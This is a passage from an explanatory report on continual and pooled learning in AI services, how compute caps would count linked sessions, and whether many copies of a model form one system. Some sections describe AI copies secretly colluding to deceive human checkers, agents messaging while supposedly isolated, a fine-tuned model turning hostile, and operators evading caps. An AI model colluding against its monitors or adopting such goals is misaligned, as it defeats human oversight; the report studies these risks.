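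Another experiment used facts that had changed on Wikipedia between November 2025 and February 2026. Distillation had trouble replacing the outdated facts, while GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, adapted best. But GRPO was sensitive to errors in the rewards, and rewards based on users' reactions contain many errors. An operator may therefore have to choose between a model that keeps its skills and one that accepts corrections quickly.

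### Shared weights and separate weights

Cursor's users share the same Tab and Composer weights, so any user's reaction can contribute to a checkpoint that everyone receives. A provider could instead keep the main model frozen and train a separate adapter for each user. Learning would then link only that user's sessions, much as personal memory does.

Storing a separate adapter for each user would take far more space than storing notes. Suppose an adapter has 100 million 16-bit weights, a thousandth as many as the example model. One adapter would occupy 200 megabytes, and adapters for 100 million users would occupy 20 petabytes. A 1,000-token note for each user would take about 200 gigabytes in total.

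The amount of feedback could be a more serious obstacle. CLaaS learned from 100 scenarios, but it had an automatic checker for every answer. Cursor relies on users' reactions, which are noisier, and needs large batches that one programmer would struggle to supply. Separate weights therefore seem most practical for a company with many employees or for tasks that software can check. Cursor is exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations or types of work. A version trained only on one organisation's sessions would limit this link to that organisation's staff.

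Gabe Goodhart, an architect of AI systems at IBM, points out that people trust a model partly because it works the same way from day to day, while a model that keeps learning could behave differently for different users. The provider would have to test thousands or millions of versions instead of one. The separation would also end if the provider later used the adapters, or the conversations behind them, to train the shared model.

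### General assistants

As of November 2026, no frontier laboratory appears to have announced a general assistant whose weights change within hours in response to its users. Cursor describes its approach as unusual and says most other providers release a new model only every few months. Pathways AI's *Coasean economics of agent swarms*, written after the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, says that agents currently learn through text files inserted into their context, and treats nightly weight updates as a future possibility.

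Google's sleep framework has attracted attention as a possible step toward this. Google Research (2026) published a post about it on 27 October, but Search Engine Journal reports that the post does not mention any plan to use it in a product. The experiments used small open models, and the new facts came from documents instead of users' chats. Google has not published how much compute a sleep phase uses, so it is hard to tell how often a large service could run one.

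Researchers disagree about whether assistants need to learn through weight updates. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, Sholto Douglas of Anthropic predicted that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* argues that laboratories are wasting valuable data from the use of their models, but it also gives a case against updating the weights. If a context could hold six months of work, a model might learn a job without changing its weights. Stored text would then link the sessions, and the provider could choose what to include in each one.

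A laboratory could also update an assistant's weights without announcing it. Users would notice at most that some answers had changed, and could not easily tell whether the cause was a new checkpoint, a different system prompt or something in memory.

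## Counting the computation of linked sessions

To apply an inference cap to a service whose sessions affect each other, a regulator has to decide which operations to add together. Aguirre gives definitions for this in the first appendix to *Keep the Future Human*. He starts from a model's output and traces back through all the computation that produced it.

### Aguirre's definitions

Aguirre defines four terms:

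- **Compute causal graph:** all the digital computations whose results, if they changed, could potentially change a given output of an AI model. They include the model's inference as well as the computations that went into its input, data preparation and training.
- **Training Compute:** the total compute, in FLOP or another unit, in the compute causal graph of a neural network. This covers data preparation, training, fine-tuning and any other computations.
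- **Output Compute:** the total compute in the causal graph of one output, including every neural network involved (with its Training Compute) and all other computations that went into the output.
- **Inference Compute Rate:** in a series of outputs, the rate at which Output Compute changes from one output to the next. Aguirre explains this as the compute used to produce the next output, divided by the time between the two.

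He adds a presumption of dependence. If an earlier computation could have affected a later one through some physical path, the two count as connected unless there is "a clear reason to believe" otherwise. The burden would therefore be on the operator to prove that its sessions are separate. One argument for this presumption is that the agents METR investigated exchanged thousands of messages while supposedly isolated.

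The input to a model may itself be another model's output, so the tracing continues back through earlier outputs. It stops where a human has "provided a significant change to the input". Without this cut-off, the count for a summary of a news article might include computation by the software the journalist used to write the article.

In the example session, each new token takes 2×10^11 FLOP and appears 0.01 seconds after the previous one, so the rate is 2×10^11 ÷ 0.01 = 2×10^13 FLOP/s. The model's Training Compute is the same for both tokens, so it doesn't affect the rate.

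This result depends on treating one conversation as the series of outputs. Suppose the series instead contains every token from 5 million simultaneous sessions. The service then produces 500 million tokens a second, or one every two nanoseconds, and dividing 2×10^11 FLOP by that interval gives 10^20 FLOP/s, which is the cap. Aguirre's two descriptions of the rate agree within one conversation but differ across these sessions. Output Compute builds up across the conversations if they are all linked, but not if they are unlinked, because then none of them contains the others' work.

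### Whole clusters and shared batches

Tracing the causal graph of every answer would be extremely laborious, so the appendixes to Keep the Future Human give approximations. For a neural network that runs at a steady rate, the Inference Compute Rate is roughly the speed of the whole cluster of chips running it.

This shortcut already merges unrelated sessions. By Aguirre's conversion, a cluster of 10,000 H100s runs at 10^19 FLOP/s, enough for 500,000 example sessions. If one person is checking a contract and another is practising French, both sessions would count as part of a 10^19 FLOP/s system just because they ran on the same cluster. The shortcut works well if the whole cluster is solving one problem, as in the o3 estimate. For a chat service, it measures the size of the cluster more than the links between conversations. The operator could also divide the cluster into ten and report each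 part at a tenth of the speed, even if agents in all ten shared one store of notes.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a study of how cloud companies could help regulate AI, says that the compute used for inference reflects both how many copies of a model are running and how fast they run. Measuring the total is a separate task from finding out what kind of work it consists of.

Even the speed of a cluster is open to interpretation. In its guidelines on the EU's AI Act, the European Commission (2025) estimates the compute used for training with this formula:

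C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L the time they run, H their peak speed and U the share of that speed they achieve. In one of the Commission's examples, H100s have a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP/s and achieve half of it. If a regulator made the same adjustment for inference, about 200,000 H100s would fit under Aguirre's cap instead of 100,000.

The presumption of dependence creates another reason to merge sessions. A server usually processes several people's requests together in a batch, and Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* shows that the size of the batch can change the answers. When the batch size changes, the software may add the same numbers in a different order, which can change the result because computers round to a limited number of digits. For example, (0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) comes out as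 0.1.

The lab asked one model 1,000 times to tell it about the physicist Richard Feynman. The software always picked the most probable token, so the answers should have been identical, but the model produced 80 different ones. All 1,000 answers matched for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

One user's request can therefore change another user's answer if both reach the same machine at the same moment. This technically links the two sessions, though not through the weights or the context. The link carries no content, because the effect depends on how many requests the machine is processing. In practice it resembles the randomness in choosing tokens, and neither session can use it to build on the other's work.

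An operator can remove this dependence between sessions. Using software that always adds numbers in the same order, Thinking Machines Lab got 1,000 identical answers. The software made the model slower. In a separate test, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26, though the lab had made little effort to optimise the software. The *Batch Invariance* page in the documentation for vLLM, an open-source program for running models, describes a similar setting. An operator that used such a setting would have a clear reason to believe that sharing a machine does not make its users' sessions depend on each other.

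### Sessions as points, links as arrows

A diagram can show which sessions the four main links join. Each session is a point, and an arrow runs from one session to another if something from the first reached the second. Each arrow has a departure time and an arrival time. Researchers call this a temporal network and use similar diagrams to study how diseases or rumours spread.

As *Temporal Networks* (2011) explains, a path through such a network has to follow the arrows in the order in which they happened. Suppose three agents work for the same company:

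- At 9:30, Carla's agent reads a note written by Ben's agent. It finishes its work at 9:45.
- At 10:00, Ben's agent reads a note written by Anna's agent.

Anna's agent affected Ben's, and Ben's affected Carla's. But Anna's agent could not have affected Carla's, because Carla's had finished before Ben's agent read Anna's note. A diagram without times would show all three as connected, and a regulator who relied on it would wrongly add Anna's computation to Carla's.

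The sessions that could have affected a given session are its source set, and the ones it could go on to affect are its set of influence. Aguirre's compute causal graph consists of the source set together with the training and other computations behind it. In simplified form, the Output Compute of a session j at its end is:

Output Compute(j) = T + c(j) + Σ c(i)

T is the model's Training Compute, c(j) is session j's own computation, and the sum covers every session i in j's source set. Each source session counts only once, even if its information reached j by several routes, and only for the computation it did before that information left it.

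The four links produce different patterns of arrows:

- **Personal memory** joins a user's earlier sessions to her later ones. With 100 million users, the diagram has 100 million separate groups.
- **A writable shared store** joins any session that writes to any session that later reads. Two agents that run at the same time can affect each other. A session that can only read has incoming arrows and no outgoing ones.
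- **Periodic retraining** joins the conversations in the training data to every session that uses the next version.
- **Online learning** produces the same pattern as retraining, but a new version appears every few hours.

An update takes time to arrive, so it links past sessions to future ones but doesn't link simultaneous sessions to each other. Suppose every session lasts an hour and an update takes five hours. If two people start chatting at 10:00, both will finish at 11:00, before the update arrives at 15:00. Their sessions may both influence one that starts at 16:00, but not each other.

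If no session lasts longer than L, a link with a delay of at least 2L cannot join two overlapping sessions. Any session that overlaps with one starting at time 0 must end before 2L, so the link arrives too late. For one-hour chats, a delay of two hours is enough.

Long-running agents weaken the separation. If agents work for 12 hours at a time, the delay would have to be at least 24 hours to rule out any influence between overlapping runs. With an update every five hours, a user's reaction to something one agent did at 8:00 could change what another agent does that afternoon, provided the operator moves running agents to the new checkpoint.

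Paths also accumulate over time. *Modern temporal network theory* (2015) describes networks, such as those of emails and phone calls, in which few people are in contact at any moment. Yet in the data sets it examined, 30% to 100% of possible pairs had a path from one to the other, counting from early in the period. If a rule treated any path as a connection, a few links between companies could turn thousands of separate groups of agents into one system. Some network researchers avoid this by requiring more than one path before they say that one point influences another.

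### Reach, delay, capacity and review

The capacities in this table are upper limits calculated for the example model or the named product, and the amount of useful information is usually far smaller.

| Link | Reach | Delay | Capacity | Human review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal memory | Sessions in one account | Seconds to about a day | 2 kilobytes for a 1,000-token note, 2 megabytes for a context of a million tokens | The user can correct entries but doesn't have to |
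| Shared store | Every session with access | Seconds, or up to a few hours if a process reviews many sessions | About 166 megabytes in eight full stores of Claude Managed Agents | Optional |
| Periodic retraining | Everyone who uses the next version | Weeks to months, sometimes years | 200 gigabytes, the size of the weights | People choose the rewards, test the model and decide on its release |
| Online learning | Everyone who gets the new checkpoint | 1.5 to 2 hours for Cursor Tab, 5 hours for Composer | 2 gigabytes per billion tokens of text | Automatic tests, with people monitoring the results |

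A store of notes can hold far less than a set of weights, but it matters more as a link between sessions under a cap on operations per second, because it can join them while they are running.

How much a person can review also depends on the link. A person can read a 100-token note in full before other agents see it, but nobody can read all the data for an online update. Jackson and colleagues report that each of Composer's cycles draws on billions of tokens, and a person reading 330 tokens a minute without a break would need more than eleven years to read two billion. A reviewer can still test how the new checkpoint behaves.

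### Adding up simultaneous sessions

The totals in this table are illustrative. They are calculated from the example session of 2×10^13 FLOP/s and do not come from Aguirre or any company.

| Linked group | Sessions at once | Combined rate | Share of the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One user whose agents share her memory | 100 | 2×10^15 FLOP/s | 0.002% |
| A company whose agents share a store | 100,000 | 2×10^18 FLOP/s | 2% |
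| A service in which every session can read and write to one store | 5 million | 10^20 FLOP/s | 100% |

The company is far below the cap but at twice the level where reporting would begin, even though each of its agents is very small. The sessions linked by a service-wide store would exceed the cap if more than 5 million were active at once.

Smaller stores can add up to a large system if some agents can access several of them. Suppose ten companies of this size hire the same consultant, and her agents can read from and write to all ten stores. A note from one company can then reach the other nine, and the group grows to a million sessions running at 2×10^19 FLOP/s. The companies might not know that their agents belong to the same group.

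These totals treat every agent with access as linked, which probably overstates how much the agents influence one another. An agent may look at the store once at the start and ignore it afterwards. It would still count under the presumption of dependence unless the operator had a clear reason to exclude it. The session logs in Claude Managed Agents could provide such a reason, because they record what each agent read. If an agent opened no notes for an hour, nothing others wrote during that hour could have reached it through the store.

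When sessions are short compared with the update delay, retraining and online learning add nothing to the totals for simultaneous sessions. They do add the computation used for the update, but it is hard to say at what rate that should count.

### The update that exceeds the cap in one second

Suppose Cursor used the example model, with 100 billion active parameters, and updated it every five hours with 2 billion tokens from users' sessions. Again as an illustration:

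- Generating the tokens: 2×10^9 × 2×10^11 = 4×10^20 FLOP.
- Training on them: 6 × 10^11 × 2×10^9 = 1.2×10^21 FLOP.
- Total: 1.6×10^21 FLOP.

The training figure comes from the European Commission's rule of thumb, 6 × P × D, where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Training on a token takes about three times as much computation as generating it, because training also requires calculating how to change each parameter.

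Five hours is 18,000 seconds, so the average is about 9×10^16 FLOP/s. This is less than a thousandth of the cap and equals the combined rate of about 4,400 ordinary sessions.

Aguirre's definition gives a very different result if a regulator applies it literally. If a user receives one output from the old checkpoint and another from the new one a second later, the whole update is part of the causal graph of the second output but not of the first. Output Compute therefore rises by 1.6×10^21 FLOP in one second, a rate of 16 times the cap. If the outputs were a hundredth of a second apart, the rate would be 1,600 times the cap. Neither answer would take more computation to write than usual, and the user would notice no difference.

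A smaller model would not avoid the problem. Cursor's Composer 2.5 has 32 billion active parameters, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. At that size, the update would take about 5×10^20 FLOP, which is five times the cap if all of it is counted in a single second.

Aguirre probably did not intend this, since he approximates the rate by the speed of the cluster. A regulator could solve part of the problem by leaving Training Compute out of the rate, but this would let an operator move work from inference into frequent updates, which the cap would no longer cover. The same jump can occur without training. Suppose 1,000 agents work for an hour, performing 7.2×10^19 FLOP, and summarize their findings in a note. If another agent reads the note between two outputs one second apart, that agent's Output Compute rises by 72% of what the cap allows per second. With 100,000 agents behind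 the note, the rise would be 72 times the cap.

The definition therefore needs a time window. It could spread the increase in Output Compute over a longer period, such as a minute or an hour, but a long window would also hide the kind of activity Aguirre wanted to limit. The table compares the five-hour update with a puzzle that takes 10^21 FLOP and ten seconds to solve, the low end of his estimate for o3.

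| Averaging window | Five-hour update | Ten-second puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 16 times the cap | Equal to the cap |
| 1 minute | 27% of the cap | 17% |
| 1 hour | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| 5 hours | 0.09% | 0.06% |

No window in the table flags the puzzle without also flagging the update, because the update takes more computation in total. With a one-hour window, a company could also run at ten times the cap for six minutes of every hour and stay within the limit on average.

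The two cases differ in when the computers did the work, which took ten seconds for the puzzle and five hours for the update. A regulator could record each operation when it ran instead of when it first affected an output. The rate for an answer would then be the computation in its causal graph from, say, the last ten seconds, divided by ten seconds. The puzzle would still reach the cap. Sessions in a shared store would count together while they ran, and an old note would add nothing to the current rate. The five-hour update would stay near its average of 9×10^16 FLOP/s if its work was evenly spread. Training in a short burst would raise the rate, but it would reach the cap only if all 1.2×10^21 FLOP ran within 12 seconds.

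A different kind of window would limit how long information can wait and still count as a link. *Temporal networks as a modeling framework* (2021) mentions that researchers can require the contacts on a path to follow each other quickly, so that a long wait breaks the path. With a maximum wait of one hour, a note that another agent reads after ten minutes would link the two sessions, but a five-hour update would not, nor would a memory that a user's assistant recorded on Monday and used on Thursday.

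An operator could get around a one-hour limit by holding back every note for 61 minutes. Short waits cause the opposite problem because they can add up. If agents pass on a discovery 24 times, waiting just under an hour each time, the last session depends on one from nearly a day earlier. A limit on each wait does not limit the length of the whole chain, so a regulator would need to decide on both.

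### Reaching the training limit in 116 days

Aguirre's other limit, 10^27 FLOP, covers the total computation behind an output. This total only grows, so it doesn't matter when the computers did the work.

His approximation for a fine-tuned model adds three things: the Training Compute of the original model, the computation for the fine-tuning, and the computation used to prepare the data. If a company fine-tunes a model on its conversations with users, the inference behind the model's answers has arguably prepared the data. A service running exactly at the inference cap would then reach the training limit after:

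10^27 ÷ 10^20 = 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days.

This assumes that all its inference counts and that training the original model took a negligible amount of computation. If that training had already used half the limit, 58 days of inference would be enough to reach it. The time is so short because inference at this scale uses so much computation. A service running at 10^20 FLOP/s performs as much computation in less than ten hours as it took to train DeepSeek-V3.

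The total also carries over from one version to the next. OpenAI issued a major update to GPT-4o about every ten weeks. A service at the cap would add 6×10^26 FLOP in that time, so the second such update would exceed the limit. The company could return to an older checkpoint with a lower total, or train a new model without the conversations. It could not reset the count by training a new model on the old one's answers, because Aguirre counts the larger model's training when a developer uses it to teach a smaller one. The European Commission does not count that training. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, consider that kind of exclusion a serious loophole, since a developer can make a model's compute look small by leaving out the large amount used to train its teacher.

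The result depends even more on how a regulator treats conversations that the developer does not use. Suppose the company selects 1% of its conversations and trains on them once:

| What counts | Time to reach 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|
| All inference | 116 days |
| All inference, and training on all of it | 29 days |
| All inference, and training on the selected 1% | 112 days |
| Only the selected 1%, and training on it | About 8 years |

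Existing proposals disagree about whether to count computation used for discarded work. Aguirre says that if a developer trains several models and people decide to discard some, the computation used to train the discarded ones does not count towards the model they keep. He makes no such exception for conversations. The Commission counts the computation a model used to produce data that was later discarded, unless the data is public. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the computation for all 100 counts, because the developer needed them to find those 10. Casper and colleagues would go further and count all the computation a developer uses to reach the final system, including abandoned attempts.

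The Commission's rule is hard to apply to users' conversations. They are useful to the user even if they are later discarded, whereas a laboratory generates samples only for training. The AI Act refers to activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment", which may exclude conversations, since most people do not use ChatGPT to improve it. But the Commission's general rule is to include all compute that contributes to a model's abilities, and a conversation in the training data contributes something. A company that excludes this compute and a regulator that wants it counted could therefore both find support in the guidelines.

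The Commission also leaves out the computation used to generate publicly accessible model-written data. In principle, a company could publish its agents' notes and exclude the computation used to write them. To counter this sort of manoeuvre, Casper and colleagues suggest counting resources that the developer itself released shortly before the project began, for instance within the previous six months.

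*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) argues against counting any computation after the main training run, as impractical and unnecessary, because fine-tuning normally adds little to the total. It mentions one exception, a small robotics model called Swift, whose fine-tuning took about twice as much computation as its original training. If users' conversations counted, such cases would no longer be unusual, because a popular service could soon use more computation to answer people than it used for training.

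The 116-day figure is an uncertain sign of capability, because the computation in a conversation depends on its length rather than on what the model learns from it. A model trained on 116 days of small talk might be no more capable than before. If all inference counted towards the limit, the total would partly measure how popular the service is.

### Is a message or a click a significant change?

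All these totals depend on where the tracing stops. Aguirre stops it where a human makes a "significant change to the input", but he does not define "significant", and people contribute to nearly every conversation.

Suppose a user writes a page describing her company's refund policy and asks the model for a shorter version. Her page is clearly a significant contribution, so there is no need to trace the computations behind it. But the model writes its answer after she sends the page, so the inference for that answer still counts. The 116-day result would therefore hold even if every user message were a significant change.

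A message could have a larger effect on the links between sessions. Suppose the service also inserts a note from one of the user's earlier chats. Her new message does not alter the note, so the natural reading is that the earlier chat remains in the causal graph. On a more generous reading, a new message cuts off everything that came before it. The history of an ordinary chat would then start again with each message, and so would the history of a large group of agents if an employee typed "continue" once a minute.

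Regulators could not reliably exclude such messages by setting a minimum length, because length is a poor guide to how much a message matters. "No, use the second method" is a few words long but may send an agent in a different direction, while a user can paste in ten pages that the model ignores. A better test would be whether the person added a fact, a decision or an idea that the model did not already have, but software could not apply this test reliably to millions of conversations.

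A click is an even harder case, because a programmer who accepts a suggestion from Cursor Tab contributes at most one bit, while the model wrote the code. Aguirre's exception for discarded models gives some weight to human choice, but it removes only the rejected models from the count. By analogy, accepting a suggestion would not remove the computation that produced it. Rejecting one would not remove it either, because Cursor also trains on rejections. The rejected suggestion has changed the weights, so it belongs in the causal graph of later outputs.

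The Commission doesn't count compute that improves a model only through "lessons learnt by humans", such as experiments that help researchers find a more efficient training method. An engineer who reads failed sessions and then writes better instructions for the model would be a similar case. This exception doesn't seem to cover clicks at Cursor, because software turns each one directly into a reward without anyone there learning from it.

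Together, the clicks do steer the model, and without them Tab would not have learned when to show no suggestion. If a regulator treated a day's clicks as one significant human contribution, the compute count for online learning could restart with every update. Otherwise the total would keep growing, but at 1.6×10^21 FLOP per update the example service would need more than 350 years to reach the training limit. The regulator's choice would matter in practice only for a company that learned from a much larger share of its users' sessions.

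Approving a model's work is different from changing it. A developer may read all of a new memory store and release it unchanged to 100,000 agents. Her review could prevent serious mistakes, but she has not changed the input. Under Aguirre's wording, the tracing would therefore continue through the store to every session that contributed to it.

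## Whether pooled learning makes many sessions one system

Adding up the computation of linked sessions does not settle whether they behave like one system. People who call a group "one system" may have any of three properties in mind:

- **Shared knowledge:** what one member learns becomes available to the others.
- **Coordinated action:** members adjust their work to each other, for example by dividing up a task or continuing from each other's results.
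- **A common goal:** members try to bring about the same outcome.

A group can have one of these without the rest:

| Example | Shared knowledge | Coordinated action | Common goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers whose cars receive the same map update | Yes | No | No |
| Buyers and sellers in a market | Prices only | Yes | No |
| Two laboratories looking for the same cure, unaware of each other | No | No | Yes |
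| A surgical team | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The drivers may all take the same new shortcut and cause a traffic jam, but they haven't coordinated with anyone.

AI sessions can differ in the same way. Suppose the buyer and the seller of a house ask the same assistant for advice. Both sessions may use what the model learned from thousands of earlier negotiations, but because each follows the instruction to help its user, one tries to lower the price and the other to raise it.

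### One AI that learns every job

Aguirre expects that superintelligent AI systems could form groups much larger and more effective than any group of people, and could replace whole companies or nations. He lists the inference rate as the factor that would limit networks of AI systems as they improve themselves. In *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner* (2025), the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel describes how a widely used model could become very powerful while its copies do ordinary jobs.

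Patel thinks people are useful at work mainly because they build up context, examine their failures and make many small improvements with practice. Current models are poor at this. When he writes an essay with one, its suggestions get better after he corrects a few paragraphs, but the improvement is gone when the session ends. If a future model could learn on the job as people do, its copies would learn in every occupation and, unlike people, could combine what they learned, so one AI would in effect be learning every job in the world. Patel suggests that such a model might quickly come to function as a superintelligence, even without further progress in algorithms.

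Suppose a million copies each work eight hours a day. Together they gain 8 million hours of experience daily. A person who works 2,000 hours a year for 40 years gains 80,000 hours, so the copies would gain 100 careers' worth of experience every day. Spread evenly over 1,000 occupations, this is four working years per occupation per day. The useful experience would be much smaller, because the copies would learn very little from the ten-thousandth refund request.

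For Patel's scenario to happen, a lesson from one session has to help in others, lessons from many sessions have to add up, and the results have to reach the working copies soon enough to matter.

Lessons seem to transfer best between similar tasks. In the banking experiment by Tablan and colleagues, shared rules helped agents with tasks they had met before, but did not clearly help with unfamiliar ones. A pool of such lessons could still make one model as good as an experienced worker in a thousand occupations, which would change the economy enormously. For a runaway, experience in ordinary jobs would also have to make the model better at learning or at AI research.

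Lessons are also hard to accumulate, because new training can damage old skills and a correction that suits one user may be wrong for another.

The delay matters most when each improvement depends on the one before. Ten such improvements, each needing a new version of the model, would take nearly two years at ten weeks per version but about two days at five hours per version. *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024) describes the slow case, in which retraining passes on what happened in a conversation only after weeks or months. Most assistants' weights still change that slowly.

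Patel doubts that written notes are a good substitute. He compares them to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving the next student written instructions about what went wrong. He has seen Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, undo an improvement they had worked out together because its summary of the session left out the reason for the change. In June 2025, he estimated a 50% chance that by 2032 AI would be able to learn any white-collar job as easily as a person. He expected companies to release flawed early versions first, and Cursor's updates every few hours could be seen as one of these, limited to programming.

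In Patel's argument, "one AI" means one set of skills that many copies share. The copies could work for competing companies and never exchange a message, and each could still benefit from what the others had learned.

Patel's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025) discusses a more coordinated scenario. Some people expect companies to build a superhuman AI researcher and have a million copies of it work out how AI can learn efficiently from experience. The copies would share a problem as well as their knowledge. Patel finds this very implausible because the copies would lack a child's basic learning ability and would have to solve a problem that people have struggled with for most of a century.

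### Learning without a single agent

Eric Drexler described pooled learning in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. He expected developers to collect data from many copies of a system, combine it in a central development process, and then test and release an upgrade. He considered this a more practical way to improve AI than having each system modify itself, but he did not conclude that the copies would become one agent.

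Drexler, who describes current AI as "a pool of resources, not a creature", starts his argument by separating learning from competence. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, a later essay, he notes that people call children intelligent for what they can learn and adults for what they can do. A person learns and works with the same brain. In AI, the two can happen in different places, because a model with fixed weights can work without learning, while a training process can learn from that work without serving customers. A copy that receives an upgrade has not learned from its own experience in particular.

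Patel and Drexler agree that an AI service can pool knowledge. Patel calls the result one AI because every copy has the same skills. Drexler sees a collection of services in which the learning process and the working copies have separate tasks, and neither needs a goal beyond its own task.

He also rejects the idea that a group of rational agents must itself be a rational agent with one goal, and calls the case for it "extraordinarily weak". A theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern is often part of this discussion. If an agent's choices are consistent in certain ways, it acts as though it gave every outcome a numerical score, called a utility, and tried to get the highest score on average. But a group of consistent agents can be inconsistent as a group. Suppose three agents choose between plans A, B and C by majority vote:

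- Agent 1 prefers A to B and B to C.
- Agent 2 prefers B to C and C to A.
- Agent 3 prefers C to A and A to B.

Two of the three agents prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. A utility function for the group would have to rank A above B, B above C, and C above A, which is impossible. Giving all three agents the same memory would not solve this, because their preferences differ rather than their beliefs about the facts.

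A system can also have a small goal, however capable it is. Drexler's example is Google's translation system, which has no goal beyond translating the sentence it is given. Making it more intelligent would improve the translation but give it no reason to gather resources or resist being switched off. The same could be true of a chat session that ends once the user has an answer, though this is less clear for an agent that works on a broad task for weeks.

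Drexler accepts that a large collection of AI services could tend to gain resources, improve technology and keep itself running even if no agent planned this. He compares it to the world economy, which has these tendencies but no will of its own. This answers people who expect a single superintelligent mind, but it does little to answer Aguirre. In Aguirre's example, a chief executive loses control because her staff works a hundred times faster than she does, which would happen even if the employees disagreed with each other.

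### Could the copies cooperate secretly?

Drexler wants AI systems to check each other's answers. These checks would be worthless if the systems could easily agree to deceive people, so he lists conditions that make such secret cooperation easier or harder. The last column below applies these conditions to a widely used model with a shared store and is not Drexler's own assessment.

| Condition | Collusion is easier with | Collusion is harder with | One model with a shared store |
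|---|---|---|---|
| Number of systems | Few | Many | Many |
| Effect of a defector | Partial collusion is enough | One defector can spoil it | Depends on the task |
| Similarity | Shared histories and objectives | Different histories, opposing objectives | Same weights and many of the same lessons |
| Decisions | Repeated and visible to all | One-off and mostly hidden | Repeated and partly visible |
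| Knowledge of the situation | Common to all | Incomplete | Agents can read about each other's work |

The large number of sessions is reassuring, but the last three rows are less so. Drexler's preferred design uses a variety of systems with fixed weights and no memory of earlier problems. Each decision is then a one-off, so a system cannot rely on favours from previous rounds. Persistent memory removes this protection, and copies of one model lack the variety in Drexler's design. An operator could restore some of the protection by using another company's model as the checker and giving it no access to the agents' notes.

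His argument is about what careful designers can achieve, so it does not imply that any large group of AI sessions is safe. He warns, for example, about a learning system with internet access and the goal of moving as much money as possible into certain accounts. It might bet on falling share prices and then crash a power grid.

### When an update changes the goal

The comparison with map updates is imperfect because an update to a model's weights can change what the model tries to do as well as how it does it, whereas a new map changes only the driver's route.

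*Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) describes an experiment in which Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The resulting model expressed hostile views about humans and made violent recommendations in answer to unrelated questions. Models fine-tuned on secure code gave no such answers. Later research traced the effect to persona vectors, which are patterns in a model's internal calculations that correspond to character traits and influence its behaviour on almost any subject. Training on insecure code had moved the model towards a malicious character it could already imitate.

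A pooled update could give every copy the same harmful tendency at once. The copies would still act in separate sessions and might not cooperate, but their behaviour would have more in common than if they shared only information.

Sessions with identical weights can still have different goals. Beckmann and Butlin cite work by Gilg and colleagues, who found a pattern that tracks how much a model prefers a task. The pattern is strong for creative writing and weak for writing a phishing email when the model plays its usual assistant role, but it is strong for phishing when the model plays a malicious character. A user's instructions can therefore give one session a different goal from all the others.

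### Model, instance or thread

Philosophers have approached the question from another direction, by asking what a person is talking to in a conversation with a language model. There are at least four candidates:

- **The model** is the procedure defined by the weights and the design of the network.
- **A hardware instance** is a particular machine running the model.
- **A virtual instance** is the model as it runs in one conversation, on whatever machines it happens to use.
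- **A thread** is a series of instances, each of which receives the history of the conversation from the one before.

The philosopher David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that we talk to threads. As Beckmann and Butlin summarise his reasons, he rejects the model because it is an abstract object that does not change during a conversation and behaves very differently from one conversation to another. He rejects hardware because servers in different states may answer successive messages, and each server handles many other conversations. He prefers threads to virtual instances because a service may switch models halfway through a conversation, and the user still seems to be talking to the same thing.

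*On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, Benjamin Congdon's (2025) review of Chalmers's paper, quotes a comparison with the television series *Severance*. The show's characters have one set of memories at work and another at home, so it is unclear whether each body contains one person or two. Chalmers sympathises with the view that identity depends on memory and other psychological connections rather than on the body. If that view is right, 5 million separate conversations with one model are 5 million threads, even if they run on the same chips.

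This doesn't require the threads to be conscious. Chalmers says a system has quasi-beliefs if its behaviour makes sense as though it had beliefs, so even a robot vacuum cleaner with a map of the flat has them. The number of threads therefore doesn't measure how capable or dangerous they are.

Beckmann and Butlin agree that a conversation is a better candidate for an individual than a model or a machine, but they think that switching models starts a new individual, because the cached intermediate results carry so much information from earlier tokens to later ones. In Meta's Llama 3 70B, predicting the next word at token 101 uses 8 × 80 × 100 = 64,000 separate connections to earlier tokens, each carrying 128 numbers.

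Some of this information works like a plan. In one experiment, Claude had to write a line that rhymed with "grab it". A pattern for the word "rabbit" became active before Claude began the line and steered the line towards that ending. If another model took over partway through, it would get the words but not the plan, and might end with "habit" instead. The same model running on a different server could rebuild nearly the same internal state by rereading the transcript.

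Their account is partly a reply to the philosopher Jonathan Birch, who thinks that no individual persists through a conversation, because only the transcript and the similar weights connect one step with the next. Congdon has a different doubt. He expects that a service could switch between two models at every token and still produce coherent text, although he had not tried it. If so, it is hard to draw a clear boundary between threads.

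### Memory over time and unity at one time

Beckmann and Butlin distinguish whether an AI individual lasts through time from whether it can include several simultaneous conversations. Memory is relevant mainly to whether it lasts.

Suppose a user talks to an assistant on Monday, and on Thursday the service inserts a note from that conversation into a new one. Under Chalmers's definition, a later instance continues a thread if it receives the conversation's history. The note contains only part of that history, so Thursday's session continues Monday's at most in part. Beckmann and Butlin's account leads to a similar result, because the same model could rebuild most of Monday's internal state from the complete transcript, but not from a short summary that leaves out how the user and the assistant reached their conclusions.

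Suppose the user starts 100 agents on Thursday and all of them read Monday's note. Each continues Monday's conversation as much as any other, but they may know nothing about each other. If continuity with Monday were enough to make them one individual, two agents that gave opposite advice at the same moment would be the same individual. It seems more natural to describe them as 100 threads with a common beginning.

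With a shared store, threads can also merge. An agent that reads notes from 50 sessions has 50 partial predecessors. Chalmers defines a thread as a single series, so it is unclear how many individuals there are in such a case under his definition.

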